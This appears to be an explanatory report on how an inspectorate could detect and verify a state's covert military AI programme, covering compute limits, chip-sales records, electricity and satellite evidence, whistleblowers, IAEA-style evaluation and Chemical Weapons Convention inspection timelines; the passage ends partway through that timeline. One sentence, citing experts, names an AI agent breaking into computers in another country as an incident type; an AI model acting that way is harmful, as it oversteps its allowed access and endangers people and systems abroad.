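# Verifying covert military AI development through on-site inspection before sanctions can take effect

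## What would be banned, and what inspectors would have to show

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI used by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting satellite images to choosing missile targets. Many governments want to ban some uses of it. Some arms treaties provide for on-site inspection, in which outside inspectors visit a site under agreed rules on what they may see and do. Inspectors have visited nuclear and chemical plants this way for decades. No treaty yet bans the development of military AI, and no organization is responsible for inspecting for it. The case here is therefore a hypothetical one in which states have agreed on a ban, one of them seems to be breaking it in secret, and the others want to impose sanctions, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

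Sanctions against a state that has kept its agreement would be unjust, and few governments would join them on the accuser's word alone. Sanctions therefore require proof from an inspectorate, an impartial body that sends inspectors and reports what they find. A hidden programme can continue while inspectors gather that proof. Before sanctions slow it down, it could gain a decisive advance, meaning a lead in military AI too large for other states to reverse or resist.

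Six stages lie between the first suspicion and a slowed programme:

1. The cue is the first piece of evidence strong enough to justify asking for an inspection, such as an engineer's testimony or a satellite image of an unexplained power station.
2. Access covers the request to enter, any argument over it, and the inspectors' arrival at the site.
3. During the inspection they take measurements, read records and question staff.
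4. The finding is the inspectorate's formal conclusion that the state has or has not broken its obligations.
5. In the sanctions decision, governments agree on penalties, or fail to.
6. The effect comes when the penalties actually slow the programme.

The time to finding runs from the cue to the inspectorate's conclusion. The time to effect runs from the cue until the programme slows, so it is the sum of all the stages. To use invented figures, if access took one month, the inspection two, the finding three, the sanctions decision two and the effect six, the time to finding would be six months and the time to effect fourteen. The programme began before the cue, so whatever it achieved before anyone noticed adds to what it achieves during those fourteen months.

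### Why training leaves traces

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which developers set through training. The developer gives the model an example, such as a sentence with the last word missing, and the model produces a prediction. Training software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The software repeats this with successive batches of examples from an enormous body of text, images or sensor recordings. Correcting one weight once takes only trivial arithmetic, but training a leading model is expensive because it has many billions of weights and goes through a vast number of corrections. "Compute" usually means the amount of calculation an AI project uses or has available.

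Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which carry out many multiplications at once. They wire thousands of these chips together in a data centre, a building that supplies power, cooling and fast connections. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

This equipment gives inspectors something to look for. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief that presents the views of independent scientists rather than the UN, explains why compute is promising to check. The most advanced models require it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physically conspicuous, and outsiders can count the chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. A government can also withhold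 chips, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. Supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

A trained model has none of these properties. Its weights are a file that a technician can copy to a drive and carry out of the building, and the training code is smaller still. Answering a question with the model takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, so a state could train it in one place and run it elsewhere on much less equipment. Inspectors who arrive after training has ended may find the data centre doing other work, such as weather forecasting. The physical evidence is strongest while the violation is under way, which is another reason delay helps the violator.

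The training can also take place outside the suspect state. The Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction and so escape checks that depend on where the chips are. Governments already treat this as a practical problem. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported new US rules of 16 November that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing's objections to them.

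### Four things a ban might cover

What inspectors must prove depends on the ban's wording, and a violation would produce much more physical evidence under some wordings than under others.

Weapons that select and attack targets without human approval have the longest diplomatic history. The Turkish outlet Anews, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), explains that a person activates such a weapon, but its sensors and a stored description of the target then determine what it strikes, so the person may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. This definition excludes many military drones, because a remote operator chooses their targets, and includes some weapons that use no AI.

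An inspector would therefore have to show that a weapon can go from detecting a target to attacking it without human approval, rather than that it contains AI. This is hard to prove by examining the weapon, because a permitted and a forbidden version can have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and the approval step may be a single software setting. A state could show inspectors the version that waits for a human and load the other one after they left. To make a convincing case, inspectors would need the control software as the army actually uses it, records of test firings, or the logs of a weapon recovered from a battlefield. Inspecting data centres would be of limited help, because software that recognises a tank can be small enough to train on modest equipment.

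A ban on AI in nuclear command would cover the sensors, communications and people that a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and order a launch. AI could sort radar data, estimate whether a warning is false, recommend a response to a president, or pass on an order. Few people would consider these uses equally dangerous, so the treaty would have to name the functions it forbids. If it forbids any arrangement in which an AI system's output can lead to a launch without a human decision, inspectors would have to show that such an arrangement exists in the working system.

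No nuclear state would readily let foreign inspectors trace that path. Inspection regimes usually deal with secrecy through managed access, rules that let a state shield secrets unrelated to the inspection while inspectors still get the answer they need. In nuclear command, inspectors would need to see largely the same information the state wants to keep secret, so it is hard to see what it could shield. Proof would more likely come from documents or a defector than from a visit.

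Training above a compute limit is a very different sort of offence, because it consists of a quantity. The Australian think tank Lowy Institute, in *AI needs trust*, uses such a cap as its example of what states might agree and then verify. The fact to establish is that the operations spent on training one model exceeded the permitted number. Some invented round figures show what this involves. Let the limit be 10²⁶ operations, and let one H100 deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents then performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second:

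10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same run takes about 29 days. A violator can therefore choose a small site, which is harder to notice but has to stay hidden for most of a year, or a large one that finishes within a month. An inspector who counts the chips knows how fast the site could calculate, but not whether it broke the limit. That also depends on how long the chips ran, how heavily they were used, and whether they all worked on the same model, since a state might split one long run into pieces that each stay under the limit. Inspectors therefore need records covering months as well as a chip count.

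A compute limit would spare inspectors from having to show that a model was meant for war, which is hard to prove about software with civilian uses. The Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders could verify, now or in the near future, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and running models. It considers present techniques inadequate for looking inside a model to see what it can do. Because a cap ignores purpose, it would stop a very large medical model but allow any targeting system that stayed under the limit.

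Specified research might mean work on drone swarms that divide targets among themselves, or on AI that designs more capable AI. An inspector would have to show that particular people did work that fits the forbidden description. The evidence is papers, code, laboratory records and staff statements, nearly all of which someone can delete, move or rename. Early experiments may need few chips, and the same experiment can often serve a civilian aim. The Scientific Advisory Board's list of verification methods includes human-led audits, tamper-resistant software records, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers, who would probably matter most for a research ban.

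The compute limit is the rule inspectors could check fastest, but it has the least to do with weapons. A treaty could combine it with a narrower military ban, so that a breach of the limit gave inspectors grounds to look further. They would still have to prove a military violation, which would take longer.

### Law and diplomacy in late 2026

Existing law applies to military AI but does not prohibit its development. International humanitarian law covers weapons that use AI, as it does all others, but it mainly governs how armies fight, and a state does not break it by training a model in peacetime. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, points out that the EU's AI Act exempts defence and that the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in the military domain is not binding. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign even a non-binding declaration at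 a summit in Spain on responsible military AI.

States have come closest to a prohibition in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025) records that the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, while leaving open what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its presentation to the committee that prepared the treaty's next review conference.

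That conference, the seventh, ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November. Its members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, but did not open negotiations on a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Reuters, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations at once. Their proposal failed because the body's 128 members decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). The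 UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more optimistic and said the way to a binding instrument was still open.

Even if the experts keep to their timetable, this convention could hardly give an inspectorate authority before 2028, and then only over autonomous weapons. The talks do not cover compute limits or research bans. Some observers and former military officials quoted by Reuters want states to prepare a process outside the consensus rule. The Lowy Institute cites the nuclear test-ban treaty as a precedent. When one state was blocking it in 1996, Australia took the text straight to the General Assembly, which adopted it. But several states whose ratification the treaty requires have still not ratified it, so neither the treaty nor its provisions for on-site inspection are in force. If the leading military powers stayed out of a treaty on AI, it would give inspectors no right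 to enter the places that matter most.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. The Americans call it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese call it an AI dialogue, according to the official texts quoted by ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

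Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing two different rules. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that such systems make, and the second is that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target during an offensive ordered by a general would break the first rule but satisfy the second, so an inspector would need to know which one the leaders meant. Global Times, citing the Chinese state agency Xinhua, described Xi's position more generally, as a call to ensure that AI always remains under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military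 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

The incident channel is the more concrete of the two results, but it is no substitute for inspection. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover accidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing those reports. The channel depends on each state's willingness to report on itself, which may work for accidents because both sides want to keep them from escalating, but a government that is deliberately breaking a ban has strong reason not to report it.

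### What proposals for an inspectorate ask for

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

The Lowy Institute's September 2026 article argues that a country with leading AI companies would make a poor inspector because it could go easy on its own firms or use a visit to spy on a rival's methods. It says countries without such companies have less to gain from cheating, and it proposes Australia for a leading role in a multilateral verification body. It concedes that Beijing would not regard a US ally as neutral. The argument about motives is sound, but it does not remove the suspicion that an inspector from an allied country might pass on what they saw. Addressing that suspicion would require a multinational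 staff and strict rules on what may leave the site.

Its immediate requests are modest. It asks Canberra to fund a research programme on verification and suggests that the government support voluntary pilots in which data centres install measuring equipment and let researchers in. The country's nuclear safeguards office and its AI Safety Institute would jointly set the scope of the research programme, which would test methods such as using electricity readings to tell AI training from other computing. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, so new ones could be built with the measuring equipment. These steps are groundwork, and an inspectorate that had to act on a cue today would not have the tools.

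The Scientific Advisory Board describes a fuller system that scientists have been discussing. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its government or an international body, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notification before granting access. Governments could add a licensing scheme. Rivals with no auditor they all trust might instead rely on checks built into the chips, or on neutral data centres that they build and guard together. Experts disagree widely about whether such chips are feasible. The most optimistic estimate the board reports is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it cannot be done. In the meantime, the board expects verification to begin with developers' own reports and cryptographically protected records.

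The notification scheme works best where a commercial supplier stands between the developer and the chips and has something to lose by lying. An army that runs its own chips in its own building has no such supplier. If the state also fails to report the building to the inspectorate, as it is obliged to, the building is an undeclared site. Measuring equipment in declared data centres would not detect activity there, and inspectors could not ask to enter until someone discovered the site.

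## How suspicion of a hidden programme arises

Inspectors cannot search a whole country for an undeclared site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts (MW) of power and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. If an inspectorate had twenty teams and each needed two weeks at a site (both figures are invented for illustration), visiting 1,325 data centres once would take about two and a half years, and the list of sites to visit would not include a hidden one.

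Governments would refuse unlimited searches, because every visit exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the ban. Inspectors therefore need a lead that points to a particular place, or at least to a gap in a state's declarations. The lead should also be reliable, because a false alarm occupies a team for weeks, and after several of them a real violator can plausibly dismiss the next inspection request as harassment.

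Evidence of a hidden data centre appears roughly in the order the work is done. The owner buys chips and electrical equipment, clears land, puts up a building, recruits staff and finally switches the machines on. The earliest evidence gives inspectors the most time but is the easiest to confuse with ordinary business.

### Chip production and sales

The supply of AI chips has other bottlenecks besides TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. An inspectorate with access to these companies' records could follow each chip from the factory to its buyer. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) expect such records to give some assurance even against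 classified government programmes, because these will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

No inspectorate has this access today, so outsiders work from public information. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates chip sales from company earnings reports, analysts' research and press coverage, then assigns the chips to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten take their count from its data. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million went to buyers in China, which Epoch does not break down by company, and 3.36 million went to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest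 cluster anyone could be hiding.

The figures are given in chips but appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. If so, the largest possible hidden cluster would match Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's data centre in Texas, which Epoch AI lists at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. One owner would need every missing chip to reach that size, so the bound is very loose. But a tenth of those chips would still be enough for the site of 100,000 H100-equivalents that finished a forbidden training run in 29 days in the invented example of a compute limit.

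Most missing chips probably have an ordinary explanation. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the unlisted owners include dozens of small cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms that buy their own hardware and national laboratories. A chip maker also records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, such as a server assembler, and the chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later. A gap in the records could therefore arouse suspicion before a hidden site is running, but the chips could equally be waiting in a warehouse. The records also identify the buyer but not the chips' location, and they omit smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates separately.

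### Equipment orders and electricity

A large data centre also needs chillers, transformers, backup generators and network switches. Builders have to install this equipment before the site can run, so an order could raise suspicion months ahead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and confidential documents could help expose undeclared sites. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and Epoch's researchers read these permits to learn how many generators a site will have. A government that wanted to hide a site would not publish such a permit, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records from suppliers, ideally foreign ones.

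Equipment orders produce many false alarms because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets buy the same chillers as data centres. An order for fifty generators shows that someone is planning a large building that must not lose power, which could be a data centre or a hospital.

Electricity records become useful once the machines are running. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night than by day, while a data centre draws a high, nearly constant load. A utility could notice this within weeks, and it would know of a new grid connection earlier. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could then visit any place that used unusually large amounts of power. They also point out that governments could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because the data are less sensitive.

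Many other facilities have loads that look anomalous in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten list refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, smelters, paper mills and chip factories among the places with a flat load. A cryptocurrency mine's electricity bill would also look much like an AI site's, because its processors run day and night. US officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, the largest of them up to 500 MW. The suspect state also controls or regulates the utilities that hold the records, and it has little reason to hand them over.

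### Satellite and infrared images

A data centre is hard to hide while it is being built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages that analysts can follow from above, from clearing the land through foundations, steel frame and roof to the arrival of cooling equipment and substations. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so satellites have many chances to photograph one before it can be used to train a model.

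The report tests this on a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows fenced construction yards there five months before the owner announced the project. In April 2025 the owner said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Images can therefore reveal errors in an owner's account of a known site, but the report considers them poorly suited to finding unknown sites because even a very large data centre may look too generic to identify.

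Epoch's experience supports this. Its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, existing databases or social media, and only then look for it in overhead imagery. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognized the buildings because they already knew a similar Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centres by luck, such as Amazon and Microsoft sites they noticed while searching for one of Meta's, but none of these companies was trying to hide its sites.

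Warehouses can cause false alarms because they have the same large flat roofs as data centres, though trucks and loading bays along the walls usually distinguish them. A substation beside a suspicious building may supply a neighbouring one. Clouds can also block the view from above, which is a serious problem in rainy regions.

Infrared images record heat, so they could help show whether a finished building is in use. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched on 30 March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. The federation expects heat from data halls, chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution, but presents this as a subject for further research. Infrared evidence would come late, because a data centre gives off little heat until it runs. It could also be ambiguous, because factories give off heat too.

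### Estimating a site's size from its cooling equipment

Once analysts have found a building, they need to know whether it is large enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate this from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, and the owner has to remove that heat from the building. Epoch's analysts count the cooling units in an image and measure their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the capacity of each unit. The calculation is:

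IT power = (capacity of one unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

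Based on the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch could compare its results with another estimate, they fell between 77% and 118% of that value. This makes the model look a little more accurate than it is, since Epoch adjusted it partly to fit those same reference values. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes worse errors. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. Some ordinary commercial designs have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and the model does not cover them.

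Epoch then converts power into compute, which requires knowing or guessing the type of chip. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei chips has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW for the Nebraska site, or about 1,200 watts each. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong chips could misjudge the compute by a factor of nearly two.

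By 6 November 2026 Epoch had mapped an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 78%), leaving about 55% unlocated. Koopmanschap and Barten give a mapped share of 15%, from an earlier version of the data. The unmapped compute is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that began operating in 2024 or later, covers the United States most fully, and has not examined many smaller data centres. Inspectors need to know where compute is, but public sources can locate less than half of the world's AI compute, although they can link more than three quarters of it to an owner.

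Horinger also gives an idea of how soon images could raise suspicion. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. Epoch's analysts inferred that it was running because the images showed coloured smears, which moving fan blades produce. For another building, they had one image from 5 March 2026, showing a crane still over it, and one from 12 May, showing its fans turning and cars parked outside. The building could have come into full use at any time in those 68 days, more than twice the length of the hypothetical 29-day training run. Intelligence agencies can take pictures more often, but they would still see only that the building was in use and learn nothing about the model inside.

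### What sites of different sizes look like

A site's power draw can be worked out from published figures. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and the servers that hold the chips need more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1,300 watts per chip, based on Nvidia's data sheet. Epoch multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, which brings the figure to about 1,500 watts. This agrees with *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which gives 150 MW for 100,000 H100s with their servers and network. Cooling and other losses add a further 20% to 40% at peak, for a total of 1,800 to 2,100 watts per chip.

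The table applies this range to four sizes of site. Its descriptions and detection prospects mostly follow Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100s | Peak power | What the site resembles | Prospects of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18–0.21 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign from above or in power records |
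| 1,000 | 1.8–2.1 MW | A hospital, hotel or supermarket with chillers on the roof | Poor, because so many buildings have the same equipment |
| 10,000 | 18–21 MW | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling towers | Mostly detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 180–210 MW | A large industrial plant, such as a smelter, with its own power lines | Detectable, and difficult to conceal |

A site with 10,000 chips is much easier to notice than one with 1,000 because of its cooling towers. Towers are economic only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, so cooling towers look out of place beside it. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, which attract no attention.

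Koopmanschap and Barten place the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but admit that this rests on a single analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. He already knew where these data centres were, which made the test easier than searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its site, nobody can rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They stress that the uncertainty is large and that researchers have hardly studied concealment.

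The limit will also move as chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, but satellite detection depends on heat, and newer chips produce less heat for the same work. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW of IT power in 2028. At that efficiency, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 5 MW in total, well below the level at which Clymer's program worked. With the chips now at Horinger, it would draw more than 25 MW, so a state that depends on less efficient chips is easier to detect.

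How small a site inspectors must be able to find depends on the ban. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed in the earlier invented example, 1,000 H100s in a building that looks like a supermarket would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 29 days to perform 10²⁴. A strict limit forbids more training runs, but developers could break it at sites that satellites cannot distinguish from ordinary buildings. This problem would grow, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result each year and governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

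### Researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

For small sites, and for banned research that needs few chips, the best cues will probably come from people. A state that starts a secret programme has to recruit specialists, perhaps before it has finished a building for them. Outsiders might notice that several experts in one field have left their universities, stopped publishing or moved to the same town. This could be one of the earliest signs, but it is also one of the weakest, because companies routinely hire whole research groups and often forbid them to publish. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would monitor researchers' employment, while five would protect whistleblowers.

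A whistleblower can reveal what a project is for, which an image cannot show. Large sites also have many potential witnesses. About 3,000 people were working at Stargate Abilene in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which argues that a project of this size would be substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. The draft treaty proposed by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers incentives and safe harbour to researchers who report secret operations, as MIRI notes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). That promise is worth most to someone who can leave the country, because the inspectorate could not protect a technician who stayed, or the technician's family.

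Leaks from commercial projects can come very early. In 2026 people familiar with the plans of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, told Bloomberg about a data centre of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site might start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, more than a year after the leak. By September, according to TechNode (2026), the sources had added that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips and use them to answer users' requests, with no current plans for training. Satellite images could not have shown how the chips would be used. But DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan, and people who leak a military secret risk far more than those who leak a company's chip order.

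Testimony also produces false alarms. A worker may misunderstand the small part of a project they know, a dismissed employee may want revenge, and a rival government may invent a witness. Inspectors can reduce the risk by asking for details they can check independently, such as a delivery date or the location of a substation.

National intelligence agencies have spies, intercepted communications and better satellites, so they might detect a programme at any stage, including its planning. Public information gives little indication of how small a site they could find. Eavesdropping on the computers would probably yield little, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten see sensors for vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular building, because someone has to place them nearby.

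An intelligence agency that finds signs of a hidden programme may hold back the evidence for months to protect a source, or share its conclusion without the proof. Its government may well be the one that wants sanctions. An inspectorate that acted on such tips alone would soon appear to serve whichever states had the best intelligence. It can use a tip to decide where to look, but it needs its own evidence before it accuses anyone.

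### Judging a state from all the evidence

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem and stopped relying on any single type of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a procedure called state evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes its three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect in the field, and everything else, including news, scientific papers, trade data and information that governments volunteer about each other. Analysts compare the streams and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. A contradiction between streams can justify a closer look even if no piece of evidence seems suspicious on its own.

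Comparing satellite images with electricity records reduces false alarms. Suppose that a country has 10,000 buildings large enough to conceal a forbidden site and that one of them does. If analysts of satellite images wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent buildings, they will have about 500 false alarms. If analysts of electricity records also wrongly suspect 5%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, only about 25 innocent buildings will appear on both lists. The real number would be higher, because some innocent buildings look suspicious on both measures. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, has large cooling equipment and a constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten, who regard images and power records as independent, are therefore too optimistic about false alarms. Evidence of a different kind, such as chip sales or a witness, would eliminate more of these buildings than another measurement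 of heat or power.

Krawec went through 24 of the IAEA's tools, looked for an equivalent in AI and judged how feasible each would be. Of the three she discusses in detail, she rates a database of public information highest, because independent researchers could build one without permission. The IAEA's version collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and an AI system ranks them by relevance before analysts confirm or discard them. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating, because some AI developers already publish information about their models but could stop at any time. She gives obligatory inventories of the hardware in each data centre a low rating, because they require a central body with the power to demand them.

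Unfortunately, the tool with the lowest rating would do the most to reveal a hidden site. The IAEA compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure, and a discrepancy may mean that material is missing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sales records show a state's companies have bought 500,000 chips, but their inventories list only 440,000. The other 60,000 need an explanation. They may have failed, been resold or never been unpacked. But if satellite images also show a new substation with no declared customer, the inspectorate has a reason for suspicion and a place to visit. Without inventories, it would have nothing to compare the sales records with.

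Krawec's ratings are one researcher's judgement of what is practical, and nobody has yet tried the system on a real AI programme. The analogy is also weaker on timing, because a yearly evaluation suits nuclear programmes that take years, but a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could start and finish its forbidden run between two evaluations. An AI inspectorate would have to update its assessment of each state continuously and be able to act on a contradiction as soon as it appeared. The IAEA's voluntary scheme, under which some states report quarterly or monthly instead of yearly, would be a better model for the pace of this work than the annual review.

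### What concealment costs

Even an openly built site is expensive. Epoch puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a site with 100,000 H100s, at about 150 MW, would cost about $5.7 billion. Secrecy raises the cost because the state must give up the cheapest suppliers, the most convenient locations and many of the workers it would otherwise employ.

Secrecy also slows a programme down. Teague and colleagues studied one type of site that would be difficult to detect and concluded that only a well-resourced state could carry out a large training run there, and only if it accepted heavy costs and delays. Maintenance was the main reason. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Much of the repair work on such clusters is manual, so anything that keeps technicians away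 from the machines slows training.

A government building a secret data centre faces a conflict between speed and secrecy. The company xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual 18 to 30 months, but it did so openly. In 2025, people photographing the site from an aeroplane counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had sought permits for only 15. A government that built as fast would create much of the same evidence. If it built slowly to avoid notice, it would delay its own progress and give other states more time to find signs of the programme.

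This delay offers no protection if the state finished its site before the ban took effect, because it would have placed its suspicious orders and completed the construction before inspectors had any reason to watch. Inspectors could still search archived satellite images for the months when the land was bare, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that old images are easier to obtain than new ones.

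## How inspectors gain access, and how long a state can delay them

Once a cue has identified a building to inspect, the state where it stands may want to keep inspectors out. Several arms treaties limit how long a state can do that. Negotiators set those limits with chemicals, uranium and underground explosions in mind, which leave traces for weeks or years. A state can delete computer records in seconds, so a delay that hardly matters at a chemical plant could ruin the inspection of a data centre.

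### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The most detailed rules govern challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Article IX lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory where it suspects a violation, whether or not the site has been declared. The member must state its suspicion and the information behind it, but it does not need anyone's approval. The 41-member Executive Council of the OPCW, the organization that carries out the convention, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

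The convention encourages states to ask each other for an explanation first, and it gives the accused state ten days to answer. The accuser can skip this step, which would be wise if the evidence is easy to destroy, because asking warns the accused state.

The hours below come from the convention's verification annex, in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. They are counted from when the accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see, and they assume that the team lands as early as the rules allow and that the state uses all the time it has.

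- Hour 0: The head of the OPCW tells the state the location. The accuser can keep it secret until then.
- Hour 12: The inspectors arrive at the point of entry, such as an airport.
- Hour 24: The state has to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- Hour 36: The state has to accept the perimeter that the accuser drew around the site or propose another.
- Hour 48: The inspectors reach the perimeter. They can now watch the exits themselves and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside it.
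- Hour 120: The state has to let them in.
- Hour 204: The inspectors leave, because they may stay no longer than 84 hours unless the state agrees.

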